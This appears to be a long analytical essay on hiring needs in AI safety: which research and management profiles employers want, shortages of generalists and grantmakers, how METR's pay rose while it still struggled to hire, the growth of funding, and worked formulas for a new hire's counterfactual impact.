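| Employer in 2024 | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Safety teams at AI companies had long lists of experiments waiting for someone to run them. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's ideas, and the Connector needed people to test those ideas rather than a colleague with different ones. Organisations began to need managers as they approached 20 staff. Several had looked for a manager with a strong research vision, but found that such people were often bad at compromise and decided that being able to compromise mattered more.

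MATS started the interviews to look into a common claim that the field mainly lacked research leaders, and found it only partly true. Mid-sized organisations did lack leaders, but even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas.

The ranking doesn't show how much each person adds. Many interviewees wanted something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. If a manager lets an organisation employ five to ten extra researchers and deserves half the credit for their work, she is worth 2.5 to 5 researchers. Employers also differed within each row of the table. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team called managers the most important people it was trying to hire and expected a lack of them to limit its growth.

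The low demand for Connectors may partly reflect the choice of interviewees, most of whom already ran or worked for an organisation with an agenda. Such organisations don't hire people to develop a rival agenda. A good Connector is more likely to start an organisation than to join one, so her value to the field doesn't show up in vacancies. MATS was also receiving many applications from inexperienced people who hoped to become Connectors. One interviewee said they would have hired someone for their ideas only if the ideas were really good, and that a lot of "idea guys" did not have very good ones.

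### What AI has changed

In MATS Research's late 2025 interviews, technical organisations still wanted Iterators most, but most of them expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. For example, if AI agents made ten Iterators five times as fast, they would finish a year's work on one agenda in about ten weeks, and then need either a new agenda or someone who could extend the old one.

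Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, makes a different forecast from the same premise. In an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), he agreed that Iterators were still the most wanted but expected Amplifiers to overtake them within a year or two. He thinks that as agents reduce the technical skill research requires, how well a team can manage people and AI systems will increasingly limit what it can do.

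MATS Research also found growing demand for Amplifiers, so the disagreement is about which need will grow fastest. Kidd's forecast is more plausible if teams keep adding people. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year and that FAR.AI, a non-profit, was doubling. If a team of 40 triples in a year and each manager has ten people, it needs eight new managers on top of the four it has. But agents could let a team do more without growing. It would then need few extra people managers and gain more from someone who can tell which questions are worth asking. OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 slightly favours Connectors, since its agents were much better at carrying out well-defined tasks than at research judgement.

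Both forecasts are bad news for juniors whose main skill is writing code. Some teams at AI companies told MATS Research that the way they worked had completely changed in three years, and that agents now build entire features. Juniors often missed the flaws in agents' code, so organisations expected judgement about software design to matter more, along with the ability to recognise promising research and work well with people.

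Kidd thinks the young have one advantage, because the tools are so new that nobody has used them for long. Someone who uses them all day may be better with them than a senior engineer who doesn't. This advantage probably won't last, because an experienced engineer can learn a new tool in months, while a graduate needs years to learn good design. Kidd also said that the median MATS fellow was 27 and that a fifth of fellows had no bachelor's degree, but those figures describe who gets into a fellowship, not who finds a job afterwards.

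Job advertisements from before the latest agents show a different pattern. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* found that by 2024 most AI-related vacancies on its board were for people with one to nine years of experience, and that these vacancies had grown the most. Employers told 80,000 Hours that they would also love to hire much more senior people, but they may not have advertised for them because they did not expect to find any. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* called for more mid-career professionals who could check the work of AI systems and coordinate mixed teams of people and agents.

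The 2024 report made few forecasts, which makes them hard to score. The interviewees' predictions differed, and MATS has not formally checked them. Teichman, who conducted the later interviews, thought the three profiles had held up well but the emphasis was changing. Companies still wanted Iterators, but increasingly wanted those with excellent judgement about what to work on. Nearly every organisation had expected to need Amplifiers as it grew, and that seems to have been right. However, MATS chose the interviewees and interpreted their answers in both studies, so the agreement between the studies is less convincing. The forecasts also cover much less time than some careers take to prepare for. Someone starting a five-year doctorate in 2026 will look for work three years after the period in which employers expect Connectors to become more valuable.

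### Are generalists scarcer than researchers?

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that train and support people in AI safety, argued that the field's worst shortage was of generalists, meaning people who manage programmes, recruit, award grants or run organisations. They also listed founders, communications staff, chiefs of staff and senior operations people with special expertise among the hardest to find. They based these claims on two years of running training programmes, their own hiring, and conversations with about 30 senior leaders.

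Kairos and Constellation counted about seven programmes for work other than research, which they expected to train about 300 people that year, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 in about 20 research fellowships, or seven to eight times as many. They also estimate that the field employs a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. If so, the field trains the two groups in roughly the proportions in which it employs them, and the difference in numbers is not evidence of a shortage.

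The seven programmes prepare people to be journalists, founders, communicators, university organisers, or policy staff in Washington and Brussels. Hardly any teach someone to run a fellowship or manage an organisation's operations. Kairos and Constellation estimate that the existing routes into field-building (recruiting, training and supporting people who work on AI safety) lead to only five to ten generalist hires a year.

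Kairos and Constellation's strongest evidence is about applicants. Organisations told them that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified people, whereas a non-research post may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the basic requirements. They did not name the organisations or say how many there were, so the evidence is anecdotal, but it comes from employers describing their own recent hiring.

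The result also depends on what counts as a basic requirement. Kairos and Constellation list general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety. Suppose 300 people apply, of whom a fifth are competent enough, a fifth are committed enough and a tenth know enough about the field. If these qualities are independent, about one applicant has all three. An employer willing to teach a newcomer about the field would have 12 to choose from.

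Kairos and Constellation accept that outsiders can do some of the work. They distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes or recruiting and developing staff. An experienced accountant needs little knowledge of AI safety, but someone running a fellowship has to decide which research areas to include and which applicants are promising. Kairos and Constellation think a newcomer would miss good opportunities.

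A reader who did soft ops at a think tank covering dozens of subjects disagreed. In their experience, a really good manager can learn enough about any new field in two or three weeks, and management itself is much harder to teach. A co-author of the post replied that a programme manager in a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week. Newcomers tend to start with mistaken ideas about the field's priorities, and they can take months to correct them or never do. The co-author agreed that larger organisations can divide the work so that fewer people need this knowledge. Small organisations might do the same by sharing specialists, as another reader suggested, with each paying for part of a person's time.

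This exchange suggests that the shortage results partly from how small organisations design their jobs. A post that combines strategy, event planning and budgets requires someone who knows the field and can do all three. An outsider can handle the events and budgets if a director who knows the field keeps the strategic decisions, but that leaves the director less time for other work, and some organisations have no director with time to spare.

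Kidd, however, told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, in 2026 that he had not noticed a lack of qualified applicants for operations roles at MATS, which had recently hired only 2 to 3 per cent of those who applied. MATS is one of the best-known employers in the field, so smaller organisations may well struggle more. Kidd also objected to using "operations" for everything that isn't research. He thinks most operations staff don't need experience of machine-learning research or engineering, while an Amplifier on a technical team usually does. An employer can therefore have plenty of good operations candidates and still be unable to find a research manager.

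Kairos and Constellation call generalists the binding constraint. They say that a lack of generalists does more than a lack of researchers to stop the field from turning money and ideas into results, but they decline to make a strong claim that generalists have more impact. A small number of suitable applicants shows that generalists are hard to recruit, but not that an extra generalist adds more than an extra researcher. For that, Kairos and Constellation offer an argument rather than data. They think that governments and AI companies already have more good ideas available than anyone has the capacity to carry out, and that additional researchers outside the top 10 per cent add less than they used to. AI might also automate safety research earlier than most other work.

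One explanation for the shortage of generalists is that they lack a career path. A would-be researcher can take an introductory course, a technical bootcamp, a part-time research programme and then a fellowship such as MATS. A would-be generalist typically runs a university group and hopes that someone will offer a job. Organisations won't give untested people important operational work, and there are few places where they can be tested. Several years ago people could more easily prove themselves by starting a project, but the field now has more established organisations and networks to deal with.

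In the same post, Kairos and Constellation invited applications for the Generator Residency, a three-month programme to train generalists and help them find jobs. The programme and their own need for staff gave them reasons to emphasise the shortage. By mid-2026, Kairos had doubled in size in six months and was recruiting for ten roles. But this recruitment also gave Kairos first-hand knowledge of how hard such roles are to fill.

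The first residency took 27 people. According to Kairos and Constellation's *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026), some residents worked as chiefs of staff, and others organised workshops for experienced professionals or built a directory of promising applicants that several organisations could search. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety and began testing a workshop series on managing people, because new managers in the field typically get no training. The organisers hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs within a year. If 14 of the 27, just over half, found work as generalists, the residency would supply more than the older routes do in a year. By August 2026, Kairos and Constellation had published no placement results.

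### How good is the evidence for other roles?

The evidence on research managers comes from interviews and expert opinion. In a January 2026 article, 80,000 Hours said the job requires some familiarity with safety research, management experience and skill with people, but most people who care about AI safety would rather do research themselves. It also said that a good research manager need not be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Kidd puts more weight on technical experience. Most research managers at MATS had done academic research, worked as data scientists or come from technology start-ups and consulting, and he compares finding someone with both technical and people skills to hitting two bullseyes. An organisation can avoid the problem by having one person guide the research and another look after the staff.

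Kidd was involved in several of these sources, so they are less independent than they look. 80,000 Hours based its article on a conversation with him, though it said that other leaders had told it similar things. Kidd also oversaw the 2024 interviews, advised on those in 2025 and gave both podcast interviews. Separate evidence for the same shortage comes from Anthropic, which had difficulty finding managers in 2024, and from employers who reported a lack of supervisors to BlueDot and MATS Research.

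Security specialists, who protect models and other company systems from theft and attack, are in demand at some AI companies. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of advertisements for AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. Information security was among the main skills required in 49 per cent of 645 advertisements from six AI companies, ahead of software engineering at 39 per cent and research at 37 per cent. Across all employers on the board, the figure for security was only 19 per cent. The six companies, which included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, posted nearly half of all the advertisements that asked for security skills.

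This is good evidence of demand but not of scarcity, because Zurek did not measure how long the posts stayed open or how many suitable people applied. The board also lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers potentially important, so the percentages don't describe the companies' hiring as a whole. Few training programmes in AI safety teach security, which makes a shortage plausible, but these companies can also recruit from the much larger security industry. AI models that are good at finding flaws in software could reduce the need for some specialists or give them many more attacks to deal with. In April 2026 there was no good public forecast of which effect would be larger.

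Surveys and interviews both suggest that people with policy experience are hard to find. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarised answers from 38 people who ran organisations working on advanced AI. They found it hardest to recruit good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. 80,000 Hours did not publish how many respondents named each one. It reported that one to three years of policy experience was plenty for someone to start making a difference. If that is right, the field could reduce its shortage of people with policy experience much faster than its shortage of senior researchers.

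The few people working on governance whom MATS Research interviewed said that many technically strong candidates did not know which government agencies exist, how the work of Congress differs from that of the executive branch, or how officials make policy. Employers thought candidates had to learn much of this by working in government, especially how to judge political timing and build relationships with people who disagree with them. BlueDot's interviewees similarly wanted policy leads who had worked directly with government and could turn technical research into clear advice.

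Government employers differ a lot in the skills they look for. At the UK's AI Security Institute, 54 per cent of the advertisements Zurek analysed called for research skills and 39 per cent for policy skills. At the other public institutions, about 75 per cent called for policy skills and 40 per cent for research skills. Some government posts also require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and people who work on American or European policy usually have to live near Washington or Brussels. There can therefore be a shortage in one capital and a surplus of similar people elsewhere. As of April 2026, there was almost no recent public information about the needs of independent policy organisations, which employ many of the people who work on AI governance.

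Zurek also looked at 349 advertisements for leadership roles at 142 organisations. Management was a main requirement in 52 per cent, operations in 36 per cent, policy in 34 per cent and research in only 9 per cent. Zurek concluded that the field should probably not rely on turning researchers into leaders. The data support this only weakly, because 80,000 Hours labels each job with its most important skills and leaves out others that an employer may take for granted. Organisations also fill many senior posts without advertising them.

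The evidence that the field has too few leaders is mostly anecdotal. 80,000 Hours wrote that someone who had managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could make a big difference at a leading AI safety organisation, even without much experience of AI. Some organisations have reportedly searched for a leader for a long time. The shortage can be hard to see from outside, because a researcher may take the job out of a sense of duty when the organisation can't find anyone else. This fills the vacancy, but leaves the organisation with one fewer researcher and possibly a poor manager.

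Evidence that founders are scarce is weaker still. Kidd and 80,000 Hours both say that the field needs more of them, but as of April 2026, no incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations) seems to have published evidence that it lacked promising candidates. There may be enough potential founders but too little help for them.

There was also no reliable count of how many people did each kind of work in 2026. Kairos and Constellation's figures imply a field of several thousand people, most of them researchers, but McAleese counted only about 1,100 people in September 2025. If the field did have a few thousand researchers in April 2026, either it had grown extraordinarily fast in seven months or McAleese had missed more than half of them.

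## Can more money solve the shortage?

Many economists would say that an employer who can't find workers isn't paying enough. A non-profit that finds no suitable researcher at $300,000 a year might find one at $500,000 or $1 million. This argument has become harder to dismiss as funding for AI safety has grown. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026, it was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That is about six times as much as in 2024, while a field whose staff grew by 25 per cent a year would be only 1.6 times as large after those two years.

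### METR's search for staff

METR, the non-profit that studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, is a good test of the objection because it has raised a lot of money and increased its pay. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. It then raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. In August 2026 its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was talent, not money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, adds that she would ideally have made the team many times larger.

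| | Staff | Advertised pay for technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 20 | $180,000 to $420,000 |
| Spring 2026 | 30 | $250,000 to $450,000 |
| Summer 2026 | 35 | $285,548 to $503,116 |

The staff numbers come from TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* and Business Standard. The first pay range is from METR's advertisement for research engineers, the second from a job-board copy of METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and the third from an advertisement METR (2026) had online in June. The jobs differ slightly, but METR seems to have raised its pay by 12 to 14 per cent within a few months. It also said it might pay very experienced and exceptional researchers much more than the top of the range. METR was already offering more money, as the objection recommends, but Barnes still could not find enough people.

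Higher pay should help METR fill some jobs more than others. METR was also looking for an engineer to run its cloud computing, at up to $428,581 a year. METR required eight years of experience with cloud systems but treated knowledge of AI safety as a bonus, so it could recruit from the whole software industry. It wanted its researchers to be familiar with what succeeds and fails in frontier machine-learning research. Many people with that experience work at the AI companies, which give their staff shares as well as salaries.

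METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI companies, but a non-profit has no shares to offer. Suppose a company pays a researcher $400,000 in salary and $500,000 in shares each year. If METR matched that $900,000 for 35 people, it would spend $31.5 million a year on pay instead of $14 million. Its $71 million would last a little over two years instead of five, even if it spent nothing on anything else. The gap may be much wider for some company staff, since Anthropic's planned share sale was expected to make hundreds of its employees millionaires, according to press reports.

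According to 金融界, METR's president, Chris Painter, thought more company employees might join METR, despite the lack of shares, if there were a clear system of regulation. Lawmakers in Washington were discussing a bill that would require large AI developers to undergo outside safety audits, which METR might carry out.

### What one more hire costs

An employer that raises pay to attract new staff usually has to raise it for existing staff too, so each extra person costs more than their own salary. The extra cost depends on the elasticity of labour supply to that employer, which is the percentage increase in the number of suitable people willing to work there when pay rises by 1 per cent. If pay is w and the elasticity is ε, one more worker costs about w × (1 + 1/ε).

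If an organisation pays its 35 staff $400,000 each, roughly the middle of METR's range, a 10 per cent rise for all of them costs $1.4 million. Each new hire at the new rate costs another $440,000.

| Elasticity of supply | Extra staff | Total cost per extra person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5 | $573,000 |
| 1 | 3.5 | $840,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | $2.4 million |

We can't tell from METR's figures which row is closest, because its income and its number of posts grew along with its pay. But the table shows how the economist and Barnes could both be right. Another researcher may be available at some price, but that price may be several times the advertised salary. A donor who thinks a METR researcher does $5 million worth of good a year should be willing to pay that price even in the last row.

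### Moving people and adding people

METR can grow without the field growing, because some of its hires may come from other AI safety organisations. By November 2026, METR listed Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff. Two months earlier, Coefficient Giving had described him as chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. METR also listed Jean-Stanislas Denain, who had co-written Epoch AI's analysis of job advertisements in March. Redwood and Epoch were trying to grow too. Coefficient Giving's staff had recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood and $68 million over three years for Epoch. If METR hired Greenblatt and Denain away from them, the losses to Redwood and Epoch partly offset METR's gain, although both researchers may do more good at METR.

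Barnes has said she keeps track of this because she doesn't want to take people away from other good work. In an online discussion, she wrote that only two or three of METR's staff had been working full time on technical safety when they joined. Another participant recognised about half the staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years, and thought they would probably have worked on something related if METR had not existed. Barnes had hired some of them straight from university or partway through a doctorate, so METR may have given them their first full-time safety job without being the reason they entered the field. She thought Anthropic had relied far more on experienced researchers, and listed 30 of them from memory.

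If half of an organisation's extra recruits come from other safety jobs, adding one person to the field costs twice the figure in the table, or $1.68 million at an elasticity of one. If every safety organisation raises pay by 10 per cent, none becomes more attractive than the others, so the rise can only bring people into the field or keep them from leaving it. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger budgets, including money for higher salaries to compete for the best people. Its grantees will probably spend some of that money outbidding one another. The money does more for the field when it attracts someone from a product team, or stops a safety researcher from leaving to make AI more capable.

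Pay doesn't seem to limit the number of beginners. After its summer 2023 programme, MATS cut its fellows' stipend from $40 to $30 an hour on the advice of former fellows. Two years later, it was still rejecting nearly all its applicants. A higher stipend might help people with children or debts to take part, but otherwise it would mostly attract more applicants for the same supervisors.

### Training newcomers

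Money can also add people by paying for their training, though this is slower. For its 12-week programme in summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute, a total of $27,000. It also provided housing, meals, travel and a research manager, so the full cost was higher. For autumn 2026, MATS offered the same stipend over three months ($5,000 a month) but twice the compute ($8,000 a month).

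By the time it advertised the summer programme, MATS had trained 446 fellows, and about 10 per cent of former fellows had co-founded a start-up in the field, such as Apollo Research. Most former fellows work in AI safety, but MATS selects people who already want to do this work, and some would have done so without the programme. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they might have done otherwise, 24 per cent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent said a non-alignment job at a technology company. Fellows could choose several answers, so the two groups may overlap. The answers suggest that MATS brought some people into the field and gave others better supervision for research they would have done anyway.

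The cost of adding a researcher through a fellowship depends heavily on the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose the full cost is $60,000 per fellow and 80 per cent of fellows go on to work in AI safety.

| Share of those entering who would have done so anyway | Researchers added per 100 fellows | Cost per researcher added |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | $100,000 |
| 50% | 40 | $150,000 |
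| 90% | 8 | $750,000 |

In the first two rows, training looks much cheaper than higher pay, particularly since a donor pays for training once but for a higher salary every year. But the comparison makes training look better than it is, because a new fellow can't do what METR needs from an experienced researcher. It also leaves out the mentors' time and the chance that some people who finish won't find jobs.

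MATS's 2025 survey of former fellows is another reason for caution. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make the field more productive, but a stronger CV or a reference may only help a former fellow beat another good candidate to a job. They also help employers who would otherwise have missed someone suitable. Only 123 people replied, and MATS warns that successful former fellows were more likely to do so.

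Some of the benefit also goes to work that safety donors may not want to support. In MATS's 2024 analysis of its alumni, three former fellows classed their current work as AI capabilities. Two worked on pre-training at Anthropic, and one of those two also did alignment research. The third was in a start-up programme and described the work as boosting AI safety.

### Bringing in experienced people

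Funders can also create jobs for people who don't need years of training. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Few top mathematicians already work on AI safety, so this grant is more likely to enlarge the field than a pay rise at an existing non-profit. Each recruit will still need time to find a useful problem.

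Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution could create many jobs, but it will also compete with METR, Redwood and the AI companies for the same senior researchers. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind to find and fund people who want to start ambitious safety organisations. It believes many potential founders work at the AI companies. An engineer who leaves one to start an organisation gives up valuable shares, and if she was on a safety team, the company loses a safety researcher.

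None of this works immediately, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient Giving therefore argues that money received now is worth more than money received in two years. It also expects a wave of new donations to the field, and wants organisations to be ready to use them well.

### Too few people to give the money away

Spending $1 billion a year also takes staff. A rough estimate from March 2026 is that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they directed $1 billion a year between them, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

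In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argued for hiring more grantmakers. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving often ended hiring rounds with fewer recruits than planned, and had just extended a deadline because too few people had applied.

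The $30 million is the amount a new grantmaker would handle, not the value she would add. If her colleagues would have awarded $20 million of it that year without her, and the other $10 million would have waited a year and lost a fifth of its value, she adds the equivalent of $2 million, which is still far more than a salary. She could add much more by helping to start an organisation that would not otherwise exist. That involves identifying a gap, finding a founder and helping the project to start, which takes much more time per dollar than assessing applications. Muehlhauser wanted most of the new staff time on his team to go into this kind of work and strategy.

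The blogger Scott Alexander was puzzled that Coefficient Giving was short of grantmakers when he could name five organisations, including METR and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. He had also helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people for a month or two to distribute millions of dollars. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same if those recruits could do it well.

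Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation may still lack money. It may want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other donors' money is scarcer. Its plans may be useful but achieve less per dollar than Coefficient Giving's other options. Or its needs may have grown since its last grant, and nobody has had time to reassess them. Another grantmaker would clearly help only in the last case. In the first case the organisation needs other donors, and in the second it needs plans that achieve more per dollar.

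Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter, calculated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 on awarding grants, or one grantmaker for every 28 people. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially as many safety staff work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the number of people who could join the field with funding mattered more. That reply is fair if grantmakers spend their time creating new projects. But Abramovitch also pointed out that if money is plentiful and projects are scarce, some talented grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves.

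Another reader asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate its grants less thoroughly. By September, it had partly done so. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025, but still said a lack of staff time was the main thing preventing it from doing more.

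Higher salaries might attract some experienced grantmakers, but part of Coefficient Giving's shortage is a lack of managers. Muehlhauser said several of his colleagues had joined straight from university or graduate school and directed large sums in grants within 18 months. Coefficient Giving could hire only a limited number of such people before it needed more experienced staff to manage them.

### Donating or taking a job

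For someone who could either donate to AI safety or work in it, a donation is less valuable if a large funder would otherwise have provided the money. A $50,000 gift to a non-profit may just leave Coefficient Giving with another $50,000 to spend elsewhere, which does little good while Coefficient Giving lacks the staff to spend the money it already has.

Other donors can still help in ways that Coefficient Giving can't, by making an organisation less dependent on one funder and by supporting small projects that a grantmaker responsible for $30 million a year has no time to examine. Such projects are difficult to find because, as *We're building grantmaking AI public funding infrastructure* points out, an outsider can't tell whether a project already has all the money it needs or will close without another $30,000. A donor who knows the people involved has an advantage. The donor's employer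 can also matter, because METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

Consider a software engineer outside the AI industry who could either donate $200,000 a year or take a job at a safety non-profit that pays $400,000. Suppose that funders would value a year of her work at $1 million, and that the next-best candidate would accept the same salary and do work worth $900,000. If the post would otherwise stay empty, she adds $600,000 after the cost of her salary. If the other candidate would have taken it, she adds only $100,000. With a probability p that the post would stay empty, she adds on average:

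$100,000 + p × $500,000

If her donation is worth its face value, the job does more good whenever p is above 20 per cent. But if she knows of a neglected project where a dollar does three times as much good as usual, her donation is worth $600,000, and the job can't do more good than that even if nobody else would take the post. Donating is also better if she isn't much better at the job than the next-best candidate. If her work were worth $500,000 and the other candidate's $450,000, she would add at most $100,000 by taking the job.

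For a junior post with hundreds of good applicants, p is close to zero, so most people who could donate a large sum should do that instead. p is probably much higher for the experienced researchers METR wants. It may also be high for grantmakers, since Muehlhauser wrote that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, Coefficient Giving often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one.

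## How much difference does one more hire make?

In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team concluded from its shortage of people that new hires would make a significant difference. This is reasonable as a claim about the team, since 41 people should get more done than 40 if there is useful work for all of them. It is weaker as a claim about any one applicant, because Shah expected the roles to be competitive. An applicant who wins one of a fixed number of places changes who is on the team and what the person who narrowly missed out does instead, but not the size of the team.

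A new hire's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would have happened otherwise. It can be much smaller than the value of her work, even in a team that badly needs people.

### The replaceability argument

Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if a given person had not taken the job. 80,000 Hours promoted it as one of its main ideas in its early years. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015), Todd gives the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, another surgeon would probably have taken her job, so her choice probably saved fewer than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours used this idea to argue for earning a lot and donating it. If someone donates 30 per cent of a high salary, the next person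 in line for that job would almost certainly have kept the money, whereas the next person in line for a charity job would have done at least some of the same good.

Todd disagreed with readers who went further and concluded that working for a good organisation achieves almost nothing. The surgeon example shows that the surgeon's counterfactual impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large impact is still large. An employer may be unable to find anyone else at the same salary. Even if it can, its first choice may be much better than the next candidate, who is also free to do something useful elsewhere if the first choice takes the job.

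Todd also objected to using replaceability to excuse harmful jobs. Most moral theories that don't judge acts purely by their results forbid harming someone even if another person would do it anyway. A harmful job can also damage the character and reputation of whoever takes it.

He apologised for having sometimes presented too simple a view, which he feared had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations, including 80,000 Hours itself. In a 2020 podcast for 80,000 Hours, he said it would not be crazy to think that the top candidate in a hiring round might have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replaceability would at worst halve the top candidate's impact. This figure was a guess, and any estimate of how much difference a hire makes depends heavily on it.

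### A formula for counterfactual impact

Let V be the value of the hire's work and W the value of the work the next candidate would do in the same post, both after subtracting the cost of their supervisors' time. Let p be the probability that the post would stay empty without the hire, and let E be what the next candidate adds elsewhere if she doesn't get the job. The hire's expected counterfactual impact is

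p × V + (1 − p) × (V − W) + (1 − p) × E

Suppose V is 100, W is 80, E is 30 and p is 30 per cent. The chance of an empty post contributes 30, the gap between the two candidates contributes 14, and the next candidate's work elsewhere contributes 21. The hire should compare the total, 65, with the counterfactual impact of her best alternative, which the table assumes is 60.

| Chance that the post would stay empty | Counterfactual impact | Gain over the alternative |
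|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | −10 |
| 10% | 55 | −5 |
| 30% | 65 | 5 |
| 60% | 80 | 20 |
| 90% | 95 | 35 |

In this example, she should take the job only if the post has more than a 20 per cent chance of staying empty. The formula simplifies to V − (1 − p) × (W − E), so how much scarcity matters depends on the next candidate. If the next candidate would do work worth 95 in this post and nothing useful elsewhere, the hire's impact ranges from 5 if the post would certainly be filled without her (p = 0) to 100 if it would certainly stay empty (p = 1). If the next candidate would do just as much good elsewhere, the hire's impact is 100 whatever p is.

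Google DeepMind's safety team had many applicants for a small hiring round in early 2025, so p was probably close to zero. With the other numbers unchanged, a new hire would still have had an impact of 50. But that impact would have come from the hire being better than the next candidate and from what that candidate did instead, not from filling a post that nobody else could fill.

E is usually the hardest of these quantities to estimate. Todd assumes in his reply that the next candidate also cares about the problem and will find another way to work on it, perhaps in government or at a university. An engineer who applied mainly because the work looked interesting may go back to a product team, in which case E is roughly zero, or negative if her work there helps make AI more dangerous.

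When someone takes a job, the candidate she displaces may go on to displace someone else. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that taking a job with several applicants can free one of them to fill a post that would have stayed empty. Suppose a hire whose work is worth 100 displaces someone whose work is worth 80, who then displaces someone whose work is worth 60. If the third person fills an otherwise empty post, the gains are 20, 20 and 60, which add up to the hire's full value of 100. If there is no such post and the third person gives up on AI safety, the total is 40.

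Empty posts throughout the field therefore matter to an applicant, as well as the number of people who want the job she is applying for. For junior researchers, the chain of displaced candidates probably often ends with someone leaving the field, since fellowships train far more people than employers have places for. For people who can manage research or run an organisation, it is more likely to end with someone filling a post that an employer has been struggling to fill.

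The forum post also gives examples of people who are hard to replace whatever the state of the field. Someone who already has a government security clearance may be the only person available in a national crisis, when there is no time for normal hiring. Someone who applies for a job with low pay, little prestige or high turnover may be the only applicant.

Nobody seems to have measured p for AI safety jobs. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a 2026 post by a first-year university student, assumes that 30 per cent of a new researcher's work would not otherwise have happened, which it describes as a judgement call. In support, the student notes that applications to MATS were growing 1.8-fold a year while the number of researchers working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. But if applicants are multiplying faster than jobs, a typical applicant is becoming easier to replace.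 The post's headline result, that such a career does as much good as giving about $5 million a year to global health charities, deserves little weight. A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose estimates the post had misreported, later pointed out two errors, after which the student endorsed the result only as an illustration of what a sceptic's assumptions would imply.

### What employers say a hire is worth

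In August 2017, 80,000 Hours asked 38 people, mostly leaders of effective altruism organisations, how much compensation they would have needed to accept a typical recent hire being unavailable to them or anyone else for another three years. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reports their answers. A year later, 80,000 Hours asked 37 people what they would need to accept a recent hire having to stop working for anyone for three years. *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the results.

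| | Median, 2017 | Median, 2018 | Middle 80% of answers, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hire | $250,000 | $450,000 | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
| Senior hire | $1 million | $3 million | $380,000 to $20 million |

Between 23 and 27 people answered each question. The 2018 medians come to $150,000 a year for a junior hire, such as a research assistant or events organiser, and $1 million a year for a senior one. Few respondents worked mainly on AI, but 18 respondents also said how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone who could get a technical safety research job at OpenAI, DeepMind or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. The median was $2.5 million for a person who would otherwise not have joined the community, so it potentially covers a whole career.

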